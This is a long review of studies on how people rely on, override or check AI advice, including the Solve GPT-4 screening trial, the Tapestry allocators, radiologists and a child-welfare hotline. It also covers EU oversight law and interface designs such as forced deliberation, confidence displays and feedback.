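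A proposal had to meet five criteria. Solve's screeners regarded three as matters of fact: it had to have at least a prototype, address the competition's question, and depend on technology. They regarded the other two as matters of judgement: it had to be complete and intelligible, and good enough to deserve an outside judge's time.

The language model GPT-4 estimated the probability that each proposal met each of five criteria. To pass, a proposal needed at least 75% on all five, a cut-off the researchers chose because the organisers wanted to reject more than half of the entries. The researchers also told GPT-4 to let through only proposals that clearly met the criterion. Of the 48 proposals, 20 passed.

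Each participant screened proposals under two of three conditions, in random order: no advice from GPT-4, GPT-4's verdict on each criterion, or the verdicts with a written rationale of about 200 words. Together they made 3,002 decisions. Of the 228 participants, only 20 were Solve staff, 52 were reviewers or associates of the programme, and 156 were students. Everyone could read the full application and an AI-written summary, so even the condition without advice included a little help from AI.

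An on-screen timer counted down from two and a half minutes. If the rationale for each of the five criteria ran to 200 words, together they came to about 1,000 words, which most people take around four minutes to read. People with rationales spent no longer on a proposal than people without them, so anyone who read much of the AI's text had less time for the proposal itself.

The next table, calculated from the draft's results, shows how often people's decisions matched GPT-4's. The figures for unaided people show how often the decisions would have matched anyway.

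| GPT-4's verdict | No advice | Bare verdict | Verdict with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a criterion of judgement only | 24% | 44% | 56% |

GPT-4's verdicts had a large effect even without rationales. Adding rationales made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected a proposal as a matter of judgement, raising agreement by a further 12 percentage points. Screeners can check the application for a prototype, but they can't look up whether a venture deserves a judge's time, so a rationale is more likely to persuade them on that question.

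Solve's experts responded to GPT-4's recommendations to reject a proposal in much the same way as the students. But a recommendation to pass, with reasons, raised the students' pass rate by about 16 percentage points compared with no advice, and the experts' by only about three.

People also disagreed with GPT-4 partly because it applied a stricter policy. In interviews, screeners said they often gave a proposal the benefit of the doubt, whereas GPT-4 had instructions to do the opposite. Unaided people passed 68% of proposals, more than Solve had room for, so Solve may have wanted some of the extra rejections.

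### Whether the decisions were better

To find out, Lane and colleagues asked Solve's judges to rate the proposals separately. Good screeners should pass the proposals that judges rate highly and reject the others, so a larger gap between the average ratings of passed and rejected proposals means better screening. The gaps below are in points on the judges' scale, adjusted for factors such as the screeners' expertise.

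| Quality rated | No advice | Bare verdict | Verdict with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the competition | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

People with either kind of assistance chose better proposals than people with none. The draft concludes that people with bare verdicts also chose better proposals than people with rationales, but the differences between those two groups are small compared with their margins of error, and one favours the group with rationales. The ratings also cover only 48 proposals, however many decisions people made about them.

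A year later, the team drew a more cautious conclusion in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). The paper reported that people screened better with AI verdicts than without them, whether or not the verdicts came with rationales. Adding rationales made people more likely to follow the AI but did not improve the quality of screening.

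The latest version reaches a more negative conclusion about rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that bare recommendations improved decision quality and narrative explanations did not. People given rationales followed more of the AI's rejections, including wrong ones. The numbers of people and proposals are the same as in the first draft, so the new conclusion seems to come from a different analysis rather than new evidence. Wright calls all 228 participants experienced evaluators, but 156 of them were students.

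According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's account of the latest version, a decision counted as wrong if it disagreed with a panel of four human experts. Nobody knows yet which ventures will improve anyone's health. A screener who saw promise in an odd proposal that the experts disliked would count as mistaken, even if the venture later succeeded. The benchmark measures agreement with the experts, which is reasonable for an organisation that wants its first screening to predict its judges' decisions.

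Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, discusses the results in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, a podcast from his business school. He says that when the AI rejected a proposal that the experts rated highly, people who saw only the verdict overrode it 80% of the time, compared with 40% for those who also saw a rationale. In the terms of the four-outcome table, over-reliance on these rejections tripled, from 20% to 60%.

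That effect probably rests on very few proposals. In the draft, people overrode GPT-4's rejections about 40% of the time when they saw only the verdict and 35% when they also saw a rationale, a fall of five points across all 28 rejected proposals. If overrides of wrong rejections fell by 40 points and overrides of right ones didn't rise, wrong rejections can have made up only about an eighth of the total (0.05 ÷ 0.40), or three or four proposals. Okoone reports that people with rationales advanced fewer of the proposals that the experts would have turned down, so overrides of right rejections probably didn't rise. A few unusually persuasive rationales could therefore account for much of the result.

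Even a few such errors matter at this stage of a competition, because nobody takes a second look at a good proposal that the screeners have rejected, whereas the judges can still reject a weak one that the screeners pass. Okoone mentions that the researchers expect rationales to do less harm in work such as fraud detection, where an organisation may prefer its staff to be cautious.

### Whether closer attention led to more overrides

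In the early draft, Lane and colleagues suggested that people who engaged more closely with a proposal were more willing to challenge the AI. They measured engagement by mouse clicks, which they counted for most participants. They reported that when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a factual criterion, people who clicked more were more likely to override it, especially if they had a rationale. They called this skill "AI interaction expertise" and recommended training for it.

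Their regression supports a weaker claim. Among unaided people, more clicking went with passing fewer of these proposals, with a coefficient of −0.394 for each unit of the logarithm of clicks. For people with rationales, the coefficient was higher by 0.285, which still leaves it slightly negative:

−0.394 + 0.285 = −0.109

Among people given rationales, the usual link between clicking and rejecting was much weaker, and those who clicked a lot were no more likely to override the AI than those who clicked little. Part of that link may be mechanical, because anyone who rejected a proposal also had to select the criterion it had failed.

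The researchers assigned the rationales at random, but people chose whether to click. They may click more because they are suspicious, confused or conscientious, and any of these could also affect their decisions. The later version has a different emphasis. Wright quotes its conclusion that rationales reduce useful overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Both accounts could be true if most people stop checking when they have a rationale and a few check harder. But the evidence that rationales changed people's decisions is much stronger than the evidence from clicks about why they did so. It also agrees with the laboratory experiments in which written rationales made people accept more advice, right or wrong.

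### Allocating stock at Tapestry

Allocators at Tapestry, the New York fashion company behind Coach and Kate Spade, decide how many of each product to send to each shop. A shop that gets too few runs out, while one that gets too many holds unsold stock that another shop could have used. The problem at Tapestry was not that allocators followed advice too readily.

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compares two algorithms that recommended quantities. According to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article from MIT's business school, allocators made half of their decisions with an interpretable model, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. They made the other half with a machine-learning model whose workings they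 couldn't follow, which used 16 weeks of sales along with information such as promotions and holidays.

The allocators accepted more recommendations from the opaque model and got better results with it. When they overruled the interpretable model, shops ran out of stock more often and sold less. DeStefano and colleagues describe the two algorithms as performing similarly, so they attribute the difference to how people used the advice.

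They call the main cause *overconfident troubleshooting*, which means rejecting a recommendation because one believes one understands the process better than one does. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the formula gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the last three weeks, and a shop sold 12 handbags last week, 4 the week before and 5 the week before that:

0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2

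The allocator sees that last week's sales of 12 account for most of the forecast. She decides they were a fluke, perhaps due to a coach party, and sends 5 handbags instead of 8. She fully understands the formula but may be wrong about demand at the shop. If the 12 sales were the start of a trend, the shop will soon run out. If the opaque model had recommended 8, she would have had no particular sales figure to dismiss.

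Understanding a model can thus lead people to reject good advice for reasons that feel like insight. In interviews, Tapestry's allocators described making up stories to connect the model's inputs with its recommendations. The illusion of explanatory depth may also have contributed. At Solve, the illusion would lead people to favour the AI, because its rationale gave them a story that supported its verdict. At Tapestry, the allocators' own stories often went against the AI's advice.

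Allocators could have achieved the better results with the opaque model without judging its individual recommendations any better. If the advice was usually good, following it more often would have been enough to improve results. The published summaries don't give separate figures for right and wrong recommendations, so readers can't tell from them whether either model helped allocators notice errors.

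A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the two algorithms differed in their data and methods as well as in how readable they were. The allocators also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque one, which DeStefano and colleagues call *social proofing*. They argue that allocators accepted the opaque model because of both their colleagues' involvement and the lack of anything to dispute. That may well be right, but the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Allocators might have trusted the simple average just as much if their colleagues had built it, or they might have distrusted it for the sensible reason that it ignored holidays.

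The laboratory experiment with New York apartments avoided this problem by giving everyone the same models and changing only the display. Participants who could read the formula stayed closer to its worst predictions. One possible reason for the opposite result at Tapestry is that allocators have opinions about every shop they supply, while the apartment participants had no views of their own about the property market. Seeing a formula may make newcomers more likely to follow it, but make people with a rival theory more likely to depart from it. Nobody has tested this by giving both groups the same formula. The evidence about the allocators' thinking is also limited to 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of them decision-makers.

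The Tapestry study has one advantage over the Solve experiment, which is that it measured success by what the shops sold. The allocators therefore had to be right about customers, not merely agree with a panel.

### Radiologists with tools that give no reasons

People can examine a tool even when it is opaque. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina studied radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The departments used different AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate the age of children's bones.

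In all three departments, the tools often contradicted the radiologists' first impressions without explanation, which left the radiologists less certain than before. A colleague's conflicting opinion is useful if one can ask for the reasons behind it, but these radiologists had no one to ask about the tools' results.

Only the lung radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their final judgements. They had developed what the researchers call *AI interrogation practices*, ways of relating the tool's results to their own knowledge. For instance, a doctor might go back to the scan to look for what could have led to the tool's result. The radiologists in the other two departments didn't do this, and the AI's results had little influence on their decisions.

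The researchers watched doctors make real diagnoses over a long period, without telling them how to treat the AI. This let them see habits that a short experiment would have missed, because nobody would have thought to test for them. They also established that professionals can examine an opaque tool's advice even when the tool doesn't explain it.

The study can't show that interrogating the AI's results improved the diagnoses, or that opacity caused the other departments to disengage. The departments differed in their tools, diseases and working routines. If the lung tool was more accurate, its users had more reason to study its results, which could explain why they checked them. No department used the same tool both with and without explanations. A hospital could test whether interrogation helps by teaching it to a randomly chosen half of the radiologists in one department and comparing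 their diagnoses with those of the rest.

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to an experiment. Staff on a child-welfare hotline there decide which reports of abuse or neglect need an investigation. A computer model gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. For a time, the fault fed wrong inputs into the model, and some of the scores on the screen were wrong.

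*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, used the fault to find out whether staff noticed bad advice. The tool did influence staff, since their decisions changed after the county introduced it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong than when it was right, even for the highest scores, which they could override only with a supervisor's approval.

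So the call screeners could to some extent tell right advice from wrong, although the tool showed them only a number and no reasons. This was probably because they had heard the caller describe what was happening to the child, which the model had not, and could read the family's records. If a score of 18 appeared beside a minor complaint and a thin file, they could see that something was wrong. The Tapestry allocators also had knowledge that their model lacked, so outside knowledge does not guarantee good overrides. Perhaps it helps more when the mistake is a faulty input that shows up in the records than when the task is to predict how many handbags a shop will sell.

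The accident makes this stronger evidence than an ordinary comparison of cases. Normally, the cases where staff override a score differ from the others in ways that also affect the outcome, so the overrides may look wise or foolish for reasons unrelated to checking. Here a computer fault, rather than the staff, caused the error. Still, nobody assigned the faulty scores at random, and a fault in the records may have affected some kinds of family more than others.

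The researchers also had to define an error as a difference between the displayed score and the correctly calculated one, although a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child. The study shows that staff resisted some faulty calculations, but not that they would notice if the model had learned a mistaken pattern from past cases, particularly one they also believed. Because everyone saw only a score, the study can't show whether an explanation would have helped staff catch more errors or led them to dismiss their doubts.

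### What the law expects of a reviewer

European law relies on people being able to do what these studies tested. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This category covers many systems used in hiring, lending and medicine. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and decide to disregard or reverse it in any particular case. The Act also calls for them to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

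The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed on amendments that postpone the start date to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The four studies took place in America, and neither a venture competition nor the allocation of handbags would normally count as high-risk. But they are relevant to the assumptions about people behind Article 14. The article treats understanding as a protection, yet at Tapestry the feeling of understanding led people to overrule good advice. It contains an explicit warning about over-reliance but no matching one about under-reliance, which cost the shops sales. The lung radiologists are closer to the overseers the article is meant for, and they had worked out their own methods.

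Article 14 also mentions tools that help people interpret a system's output, and a developer could easily offer written rationales as one. At Solve, such rationales apparently made people miss more of the AI's wrong rejections, and Solve's own experts were no more likely to resist the AI's rejections than the students were. All of them were free to override the AI, but a time limit made careful checking difficult. Neither article sets a minimum time per case. The law also doesn't specify who pays for the reviewer's effort. Wharton points out that this effort becomes harder to motivate as the AI gets more reliable.

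An older rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that a contract requires and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In these two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome.

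Much therefore depends on the word "solely". If a bank employee approves each refusal that a model recommends, the bank may argue that a human made the decision. Under guidance from European data-protection authorities, the human review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a contract.

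The rate at which reviewers disagree with a system is poor evidence of whether their review is more than a formality. At Solve, people's decisions differed from GPT-4's 27% of the time without a rationale and 25% of the time with one. The two groups would look equally independent to an inspector, although one apparently corrected twice as many of the wrong rejections as the other. A very low rate of disagreement is just as hard to interpret. If a system is right 99% of the time, a careful reviewer and one who never opens a file will both agree with nearly all its decisions.

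Human intervention under Article 22 usually starts after the system has reached its decision. The reviewer may see the refusal and the system's reasons before looking at anything else, much like the people at Solve who had rationales. However, the applicant can add information the system never had, such as an explanation for a gap in employment. The reviewer is then more like the hotline staff, who had heard the caller.

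## Designs meant to make people check the right cases

A reviewer who sees the system's verdict first can accept it without forming a view of the case. Designers have tried to prevent this by changing when the advice appears, what comes with it and what people learn afterwards. Under the review rule, such a design is worth using only if it directs people's effort towards checking wrong advice. If it just makes them doubt everything, they will catch more errors but also change more right decisions to wrong ones.

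### Making people think before they accept

*Forced deliberation*, which researchers call cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely study individual explanations and instead form a general opinion of how competent the system is.

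In the experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it named the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Its explanation gave the carbohydrate reduction and the similarity in flavour for each replacement it proposed.

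Some participants saw the advice and explanation straight away. Others had one of three forcing designs. In the first, they answered before seeing the advice and could then revise. In the second, they waited 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image, and in the third, they had to click a button to see the advice. The table shows the results for participants' first choice, which was the ingredient to remove. The middle column is calculated from the others.

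| Assistance | Right choice, all meals | Right choice when the AI was right | Right choice when the AI was wrong | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 40% | 49% | – |
| Advice shown at once | 56% | 72% | 8% | 64% |
| Forced deliberation | 57% | 67% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing designs reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points but left overall accuracy almost unchanged, apparently because people also rejected more correct advice. The three designs didn't differ significantly. On meals the AI got wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI.

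Forcing seems to have made participants somewhat better at choosing when to ignore the AI. Their overall accuracy was 57%. If they had just ignored the AI more often, without choosing better when to do so, they would have had to ignore it on about 46% of all meals to get 27% of the meals where the AI was wrong right, and their overall accuracy would have dropped to about 50%. The evidence is weaker for the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement. On that task, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

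Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Per 100 meals, forcing deliberation corrected about five more errors and lost about four right answers. If the AI had been wrong only 5% of the time and people had behaved the same way, it would have corrected one more error and lost about five right answers. These rough figures suggest that a good system should not force deliberation on every case. Buçinca and colleagues propose forcing it only where a model predicts that it will improve the decision.

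Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to do best on the AI's errors with the displays they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses its interface by user preference could therefore pick one that leaves users worse at catching those errors. The researchers also excluded 49 of the 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate, so the results leave out these careless people, the kind who most need a forcing design.

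Buçinca and colleagues also measured *need for cognition*, a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They conclude that forcing mainly helped people who scored high on it, and warn that such designs could widen the gap between high and low scorers. On the full task, high scorers improved from 2% to 11% on meals the AI got wrong, and low scorers only from 3% to 6%. But on the choice of ingredient to remove, the two groups improved almost equally, high scorers from 8% to 29% and low scorers from 9% to 26%.

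### Later tests of forced deliberation

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

Another approach withholds part of the explanation so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, one on finding the shortest path through a network (264 people) and one on correcting spelling and grammar (210 people). Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. People can check the answers to both tasks fairly easily once they see them, so hiding part of the answer probably also hid part of what they needed to check it. This fits Fok and Weld's view that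 explanations help by making answers easier to verify.

Forcing people to think doesn't ensure that they think about the right thing. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans for writing tasks, along with drafts based on those plans. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final feedback, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps, a second had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, a third had to do both, and a fourth did neither.

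People who identified assumptions missed the fewest errors, significantly fewer than those who answered the what-if questions, who missed the most. The assumptions group also rejected the fewest sound plans, so the questions about assumptions may have helped people tell sound plans from flawed ones as well as making them more critical. However, neither group differed significantly from people who had no questions in these pairwise comparisons, and answering both kinds had no clear benefit. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful.

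Someone can answer a what-if question and still miss a flaw in the plan. They might work out the effect of changing step three, for example, without noticing that step four is missing. A question about the plan's assumptions addresses the error more directly. Similarly, a lender could ask a loan officer which facts about the applicant a verdict depends on, instead of making the officer wait.

*Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) cites several studies warning that the apparent benefits of answering first may come from people moving towards the AI's answers, including wrong ones. Similarly, the sleep scorers' totals improved when they used the AI as a later check, mostly because they added more marks.

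### Evidence for and against each option

Forced deliberation still centres on the system's recommendation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that such designs explain only the recommended option and give people little help with the alternatives. He proposes showing no recommendation. The system would narrow down the plausible options and offer evidence for and against each, and people would decide which evidence to examine. For the 22-year-old who wanted a car loan, an officer would see that her age counted towards rating her a good risk and the loan amount towards rating her a bad one, but would not see the model's prediction.

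This design is meant to get people to compare the options themselves rather than decide whether to agree with a machine. It could improve decisions, but it gives no advice to accept or reject, so the four-outcome table doesn't apply. Experimenters have to compare the quality of the final decisions instead.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested the idea with 375 people in Germany. Each participant estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age, education and working hours. The assistance came from a simple model that would have classified 15 of the 20 individuals in the pool correctly. To produce evidence for and against, Kornowicz separated the model's feature attributions by direction and showed them as bar charts and text.

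He scored the estimates with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what was true. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the person earns more than the median and 0.64 if not. Always answering 50% gives 0.25.

| Display | Average Brier score | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
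| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

Evidence on request is the design closest to Miller's proposal, and it had the worst average score. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so this doesn't show that the design did harm. But people took about ten seconds longer than with a bare recommendation, with no measurable benefit. About 63% of people opened the evidence for every individual, although their bonus of up to £6 depended on accuracy.

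The experiment wasn't a strong test. Four estimates per person give a noisy measure of skill, and the model was only slightly better than unaided people, so people could learn little from it. The displayed evidence also came from the model's own attributions. If the model gave too much weight to a university degree, the display would present the degree as strong evidence even with the verdict hidden.

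Kornowicz describes an earlier experiment by Le and colleagues that had a better result. Participants classified house prices as low, medium or high from six features, and those who saw evidence for several options made better decisions without taking longer. The display showed some evidence from the start, so participants didn't have to ask for it. The simpler task may also have made the evidence easier to use. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

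### The same accuracy with a different threshold

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) looked for effects that accuracy scores might miss. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words from a puzzle full of misleading clues. The AI was right 70% of the time. Participants completed ten practice puzzles with feedback and ten test puzzles without it.

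Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the displays. In this experiment, d′ measures how well people distinguish sets with the theme from sets without it, not how well they distinguish right advice from wrong. The other measure, c, is how much evidence they need before saying that a theme is present. The values below come from the paper's regression.

| Display | Threshold (c) |
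|---|---|
| No AI | 1.16 |
| Evidence to explore, no recommendation | 1.07 |
| Recommendation only | 0.97 |
| Recommendation and evidence to explore | 0.95 |
| Recommendation with explanation and uncertainty | 0.82 |

All three displays with a recommendation lowered the threshold significantly, and the one with an explanation lowered it most. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation did not lower it significantly. People who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at it but no less likely to change their threshold.

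Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. Their example is a forensic analyst who comes to need less evidence before naming a suspect, which would lead to more false accusations even if overall accuracy stayed the same. The threshold is therefore worth measuring, but a lower one is not always worse. Every threshold in the table is above zero, so people were reluctant to say that a theme was present. Suppose that d′ is 1 and half the sets contain the theme. With a threshold of 1.16, people would recognise the theme in about 26% of the sets that contain it and wrongly report it in 5% of the others, for an accuracy of about 60%. Lowering the threshold to 0.82 would raise these figures to 37%, 9% and 64%.

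In that example, the recommendation and explanation would bring people closer to the best threshold. But an analyst for whom a false accusation is far worse than a missed suspect would still be right to keep the higher threshold. The design without a recommendation preserved people's usual threshold, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for a recommendation without an explanation. An organisation could spend that extra time preserving a threshold that was wrong to begin with.

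### Showing the system's confidence

A confidence figure for each case takes the user almost no time to read and could direct attention to the verdicts most likely to be wrong. Cau and Spano's loan experiment tested how people respond to such figures. Most of the 288 participants saw the AI's verdict, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Some also saw an explanation in the form of feature attributions, a rule, similar past cases or counterfactuals.

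High AI confidence multiplied the odds that participants followed the verdict by about 3.4 and lowered the mental effort they reported. The effect was much the same with every type of explanation, so the explanations neither strengthened nor replaced people's response to confidence. Participants rated the information about the AI as more important to their decision than the explanation when the AI was confident, and about equally important when it was unsure.

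But in this experiment the confidence figures were no guide to which verdicts to doubt. Cau and Spano had balanced the eight applications by confidence and by whether the AI was right, so high-confidence verdicts were wrong as often as low-confidence ones. This is a useful way to isolate the effect of confidence on behaviour, but it doesn't test whether a well-calibrated figure helps people tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

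The result for counterfactuals was more encouraging. Cau and Spano's regressions seem to show that counterfactuals helped people reject wrong advice without making them reject more right advice, so people got better at telling the two apart. This reading assumes that wrong verdicts are the reference category, as the figures suggest. If so, counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 when the AI was wrong, but by only 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03 when it was right. Cau and Spano read the result differently, saying that counterfactuals made people rely on the AI more when it was right. A description of what would have reversed a verdict may show an officer how easily that verdict could have changed. However, the analysis was exploratory, and people found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature attributions.

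A second paper, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), combined data from 146 participants in loan experiments and 96 who had screened job applicants. It compared feature attributions with explanations based on rules or on the model's general behaviour. When the AI was right, people made more correct decisions if they saw attributions, and more still if the AI's confidence was also high. Accuracy calculated from the regression was 49% with neither attributions nor high confidence, and 81% with both. Because this analysis covers only cases where the AI was right, it shows that people followed more advice but not whether they were better at choosing which advice to follow.

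The analysis of wrong verdicts covers only those the AI was unsure about. Attributions apparently reduced over-reliance among people with a low need for cognition but increased it among people with a high need. Cau and Spano suggest that the second group may use the details to persuade themselves to accept the verdict.

The evidence for this reversal is weak, because it comes from only 133 decisions and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). The paper also gives conflicting figures. According to the text, attributions reduced copying from 28% to 11% in one group and raised it from 17% to 24% in the other, but the regression coefficients imply changes from 81% to 62% and from 67% to 80%. The full loan experiment found no difference in accuracy between the two groups, and in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, forcing helped people who enjoy thinking at least as much as others.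 A lender therefore has little basis for tailoring displays to its officers' personalities.

A general warning is even simpler. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute ran three experiments in a medical setting, comparing two ways of giving the same percentage, as the AI's accuracy or as its risk of error. They concluded that warning people about errors makes them less likely to adopt an AI's biases. Such a warning may make people more careful, but like the accuracy figures in the mammogram experiment, it can't show them which case to check.

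### Telling people how each case turned out

With outcome feedback, people learn the right answer after each decision. If they also see explanations, they could learn where a system fails. Suppose a loan officer sees that the system refused several applicants mainly because they rented their homes, and later learns that most such applicants repay. The officer can then check refusals based on renting. Without the explanations, the officer would learn how often the system is wrong but might not notice that the errors involve renters.

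In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 74 experiments from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They measured *synergy*, the performance of people with AI minus that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the AI is better alone, a team can achieve positive synergy only by overriding it in the right cases, so positive synergy is reasonable evidence that people can tell which advice to override.

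On average, the 74 experiments showed negative synergy. When people had explanations but no feedback, synergy was −0.31 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.48 to −0.11. When they had both, it was +0.30, but the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, included zero. Feedback made no clear difference without explanations.

So it is uncertain whether teams with feedback and explanations beat the better of the two. There is stronger evidence that they did better than teams with explanations alone, with a difference of 0.60 and an interval from 0 to 0.94.

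It is much less certain that feedback caused the difference. Only ten of the 74 experiments gave feedback and none varied it, so the comparison is between experiments that also had different tasks, systems and participants. The result for feedback with explanations comes from 24 effect sizes in four papers. Berger and colleagues checked other features of the studies one at a time, and the direction of the result held in all 12 analyses, but four papers can differ from the rest in several ways at once. For example, Vaccaro and colleagues had found positive synergy when people were better than the AI, so the choice of task alone can make a team look successful.

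Comparisons within the four papers also offer little support for explanations. In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment on reoffending and incomes, explanations made no significant difference even though people got feedback on every case. In Bansal and colleagues' work with reviews and law-school questions, recommendations improved performance and explanations added nothing, according to Kornowicz. These comparisons of advice with and without explanations are randomised, so they deserve more weight than a comparison across papers. Marusich and colleagues' participants also got feedback on every case, and written narratives didn't make them more accurate.

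The tests may have been too short for people to learn much. The typical experiment in the collection had 30 cases, and only three of the ten with feedback examined how people's behaviour changed over time. Berger and colleagues reanalysed three datasets case by case and found that people learned to follow a better AI more closely when they had informative signals. This change in adherence could happen without people learning which advice to reject.

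An experimenter could settle much of this by randomly assigning people to receive feedback, explanations, both or neither, and measuring how often they followed right and wrong advice early and late on. Feedback is easiest to provide when outcomes are known soon, such as whether stock sells. A lender may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted, and never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Feedback would therefore show loan officers their mistaken approvals but not their mistaken refusals.

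### How the designs compare

| Design | Telling right advice from wrong | Following advice overall | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced deliberation | Better in one experiment, on one of two steps | Usually lower | Time on every case, less popular |
| Questions about assumptions | Possibly better | Little clear change | Answering questions about each plan |
| Evidence for and against | Not directly measurable without a recommendation | No recommendation to follow | About 10 to 20 seconds per case |
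| Case-by-case confidence | Depends on calibration | Higher when the AI is confident | Almost no time |
| Counterfactuals | Possibly better, from an exploratory analysis | Lower for wrong advice | Harder to understand |
| Feedback with explanations | Possibly better, but never tested directly in the 74 experiments | Can rise if the AI is better | Needs prompt and complete outcomes |

Forced deliberation has the best direct evidence of helping people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, but the gain came from a single task and didn't raise overall accuracy. General warnings, like Jain and colleagues' display of arguments on both sides, make people follow advice less often without showing them which cases to check. Confidence figures are the easiest way to direct attention, as long as someone regularly checks that they are still calibrated.

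A sensible combination would use confidence to choose the cases and forced deliberation to improve the reviews. An officer would see most verdicts immediately, but would first have to answer independently on the uncertain cases and on a random sample of the confident ones. This would spare people from studying hundreds of correct verdicts, though none of these experiments tested the combination.

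None of these studies tested a design in long use. Buçinca and colleagues' participants finished in about 15 minutes, and Kornowicz's made four decisions. All 370 effect sizes in the reanalysis came from laboratory or online experiments, and 332 came from experiments with a single session. At work, people may learn to type a quick guess when they have to answer first, or may read their email when they have to wait 30 seconds.

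There are reasons to expect such habits. In a University of Munich thesis, Zhang found that people were especially prone to over-rely on an AI after using it repeatedly, and that common feature-based explanations couldn't effectively prevent this. *Who Does What?* mentions research suggesting that forcing designs can make automation bias worse, as well as "alert fatigue" among physicians, who stop responding to warnings when they see too many. Matschak and colleagues add that people have a reason to save effort when they make many similar decisions with little at stake in each.

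An organisation could test whether a design keeps staff deliberating by giving it to a random half of them and following both halves for several months. It would need enough cases with known answers, including some with wrong advice, to measure how often each group followed right and wrong advice at the start and at the end. If staff using the design came to follow both right and wrong advice more often, they would have stopped deliberating, even if they still completed every step on the screen.
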